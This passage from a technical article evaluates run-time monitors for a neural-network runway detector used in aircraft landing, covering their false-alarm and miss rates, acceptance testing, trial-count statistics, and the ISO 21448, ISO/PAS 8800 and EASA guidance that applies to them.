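| Fog | 29.3% | 27% | 13% |
| Frosted blur | 40.7% | 20% | 18% |
| Brightness | 60.5% | 34% | 25% |
| Defocus blur | 61.6% | 21% | 40% |
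| Random noise | 81.6% | 6% | 46% |

With heavy noise, the layer check did far worse than chance. It rejected nearly half of the correct answers and accepted 94% of the wrong ones. Dario and colleagues explain that a disturbance to the network also disturbs a monitor tied to it. Another likely reason is that the check reads one set of values for each runway the detector reports, so there may be nothing to check when noise hides the runway completely.

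The unfamiliar-input monitor rejected every image with heavy noise, which is reasonable because four in five answers on those images were wrong. In the heaviest fog, the detector was still right on 71% of images, but the monitor rejected 94% of the correct answers. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare, and fog is outside the system's intended conditions. Overall, they conclude that the monitors reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems.

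The study provides little evidence about monitoring layers farther from the output, because its layer check uses only the layer next to the output. It also doesn't compare the boxes with a stricter threshold on the detector's own confidence.

### An objection from safety engineering

A safety engineer normally derives a monitor's rules from hazards. For example, if a robot arm could crush someone's hand, a rule might limit the arm's force when a person is near. Dario and colleagues object that rules on neuron values are "opaque and uninformative" for this purpose. A rule that neuron 17 must stay between 0 and 0.04 has no visible connection to the hazard of an aircraft landing beside the runway, so an engineer can't judge whether the limit is right or what the rules leave out.

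The best approach is to judge the whole monitor by its measured effect, as Dario and colleagues do using safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. Similarly, people trust a smoke alarm because it goes off in test fires, even though the light levels its sensor measures mean nothing to them.

This reply answers only part of the objection. Measurements cover only the conditions tested, and a rule that people understand helps them predict what happens in other conditions. An engineer who looked at the box limits would have had no warning that the landing monitor would accept most errors in heavy noise.

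Some monitors avoid the problem by using rules with a clear meaning. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes FAME, a framework that links each safety goal to a formal rule, then to the monitor's verdicts and a log of them. Schwalbe and colleagues' rule that body parts belong to a person also has a clear meaning, although the probes that recognise the body parts still need testing. The case for using a layer check without such rules depends almost entirely on the quality of the test.

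### An acceptance test

A reasonable test has six steps:

1. State the hazard and the output that could cause it. "The aircraft steers towards a point beside the runway" is more useful than "the network receives an unfamiliar input". Define an error precisely, including any limit such as the overlap of 0.7.
2. Fix the network, the watched layers, the reference, the threshold and the response to an alarm before opening the test data. If the results lead to any change, the next test needs fresh data.
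3. Test on threats that played no part in the design. If engineers used blur and brightness to choose the threshold, they could reserve noise and fog for the test. Include ordinary inputs to measure false alarms.
4. Report detection and false-alarm rates for each class and condition, with the number of cases behind each figure.
5. Run the whole system through the same scenarios with the monitor on and off. Add a run with a final-confidence check at the same false-alarm rate.
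6. Repeat the test after every change to the network, including compression, and after any change to the camera or image processing.

Results are hard to break down by condition. *CUBICS* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate failure rates by situation, notes that run-time monitors typically report only whether something has violated a limit. They don't estimate the probability of failure in rain or at night. It can also be unclear which condition applies, for example in light drizzle at dusk. Engineers should decide how to classify such cases before they see the results, so that they can't move an inconvenient failure to another category.

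Testing the whole system matters because rates per image can be misleading. The landing monitor rejected about 8% of correct answers. Over an approach with 30 images that the detector gets right, the chance of at least one false alarm could be 8% if the images always trigger alarms together, or 93% if the alarms are independent. How many landings this disrupts depends on how the system responds to an alarm. Skipping a single image might do no harm, while abandoning the landing after one alarm would make the system useless.

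Running each scenario twice, with and without the monitor, also reveals harm that the monitor causes. Suppose 12 of 1,000 simulated landings are unsafe without the monitor and 9 are unsafe with it. These totals don't show whether the monitor only prevented three unsafe landings, or prevented five and caused two new ones, perhaps by rejecting a correct position at a critical moment.

### How many trials are enough

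If a monitor misses a share m of the failures it should catch, the probability that it misses none in n independent trials is

(1 − m)ⁿ

A monitor with a 1% miss rate has a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 4.9%, of making no misses in 300 independent trials. If engineers observe no misses in 300 such trials, they can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. For other numbers of trials with no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

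Allowing some misses requires a longer test for the same conclusion:

| Misses allowed | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

Engineers have to choose a row in advance. If they plan 299 trials, see one miss and then continue to 473, they give a poor monitor an extra chance to pass.

Each trial must be a failure that the monitor should catch. If the network is wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs, finding 300 errors takes about 30,000 labelled inputs. Establishing a separate 1% limit for each of ten weather conditions would take 300 errors in each condition.

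Even a good monitor can fail this test. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5% would get through 300 trials without a miss only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would do so 74% of the time. Most layer checks for wrong answers have much higher miss rates. SelfChecker missed 36% of errors in its replication, and testing such a monitor on 300 errors would estimate its miss rate to within about 5 percentage points.

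The trials must also be independent. The landing study has about 28 test images per runway. If the results for images of the same runway had a correlation of 0.5, the 2,212 images would provide only as much evidence as about 150 independent ones. Counting runways or separate flights as trials is safer than counting images.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the number of trials in advance. The inequality limits the gap between the observed and true failure rates without using the fact that failures are rare, so in its standard form it requires about 15,000 trials without a miss for the 1% limit, compared with 299 above. For the proposal's example, a limit of one failure in a billion with 99% confidence, it requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ trials. Even the simpler calculation requires 4.6 billion without a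 failure. No practical test of a camera system could supply that many independent cases, so engineers need other evidence for such strict limits.

### What standards and aviation guidance ask

Two documents from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, cover most of this subject for road vehicles. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a system fails to perceive its surroundings correctly. It explicitly applies to functions that use machine learning. The 2022 edition added a clause on the period after customers start using a function, and gives field monitoring of incidents as an example. Field monitoring records problems for engineers to correct later, while a layer check has to act within milliseconds. The standard also includes restricting a function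 and handing over control among its ways to reduce risk, and an alarm from a layer check could trigger either one.

One check on a network's hidden layers may fall under several standards. ISO 21448 covers wrong outputs from a working network, but not electronic faults such as flipped bits, which fall under the ISO 26262 series, or attacks, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434. Developers who claim that a check catches all three need separate evidence for each.

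ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to AI. It covers choosing metrics and thresholds, technical safety measures during operation, and re-validation and re-approval after retraining. It also covers AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so a trained detector would itself be covered. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the document requires monitoring during operation and new approval for any modified AI system before release.

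ISO/PAS 8800 gives principles for building a safety argument for each project, but doesn't detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO explains that AI has too many uses for one set of detailed requirements. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes one such safety argument for SMIRK, an automotive system. It combines a structured safety case with a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, which can keep unreliable outputs from directly affecting the system's behavior. Both ISO documents are due for revision, ISO 21448 since October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 since February 2026.

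The main European aviation guidance is a concept paper by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2024) on machine learning that assists or works with people. It starts from the operational design domain. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) explains that the guidance calls for measurable limits on how far performance may drop on new data, and for evidence that the network behaves stably throughout its domain, including in rare cases. A finite set of tests can't prove such stability for a large input space. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues also cite a review which found that run-time monitoring, formal verification and design restrictions each meet only some certification objectives. A layer check can therefore contribute to certification but can't replace evidence about the network itself.

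EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. It published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, but EASA's public summary doesn't mention run-time monitors. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026.

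Stronger evidence is possible when the inputs are few enough to list. Christensen and colleagues trained networks to reproduce tables of collision-avoidance advice for aircraft, then ran every entry through them and stored the ones they got wrong. In use, the system checks the stored list first and uses the network only if the input isn't there. The networks reproduced at least 97% of the advice, and the list corrected the rest, so the output was right at every point in the table. This guarantee doesn't automatically cover values between the points. Camera images have far too many possible values to list, so the evidence for a vision network's monitor has to come from tests.
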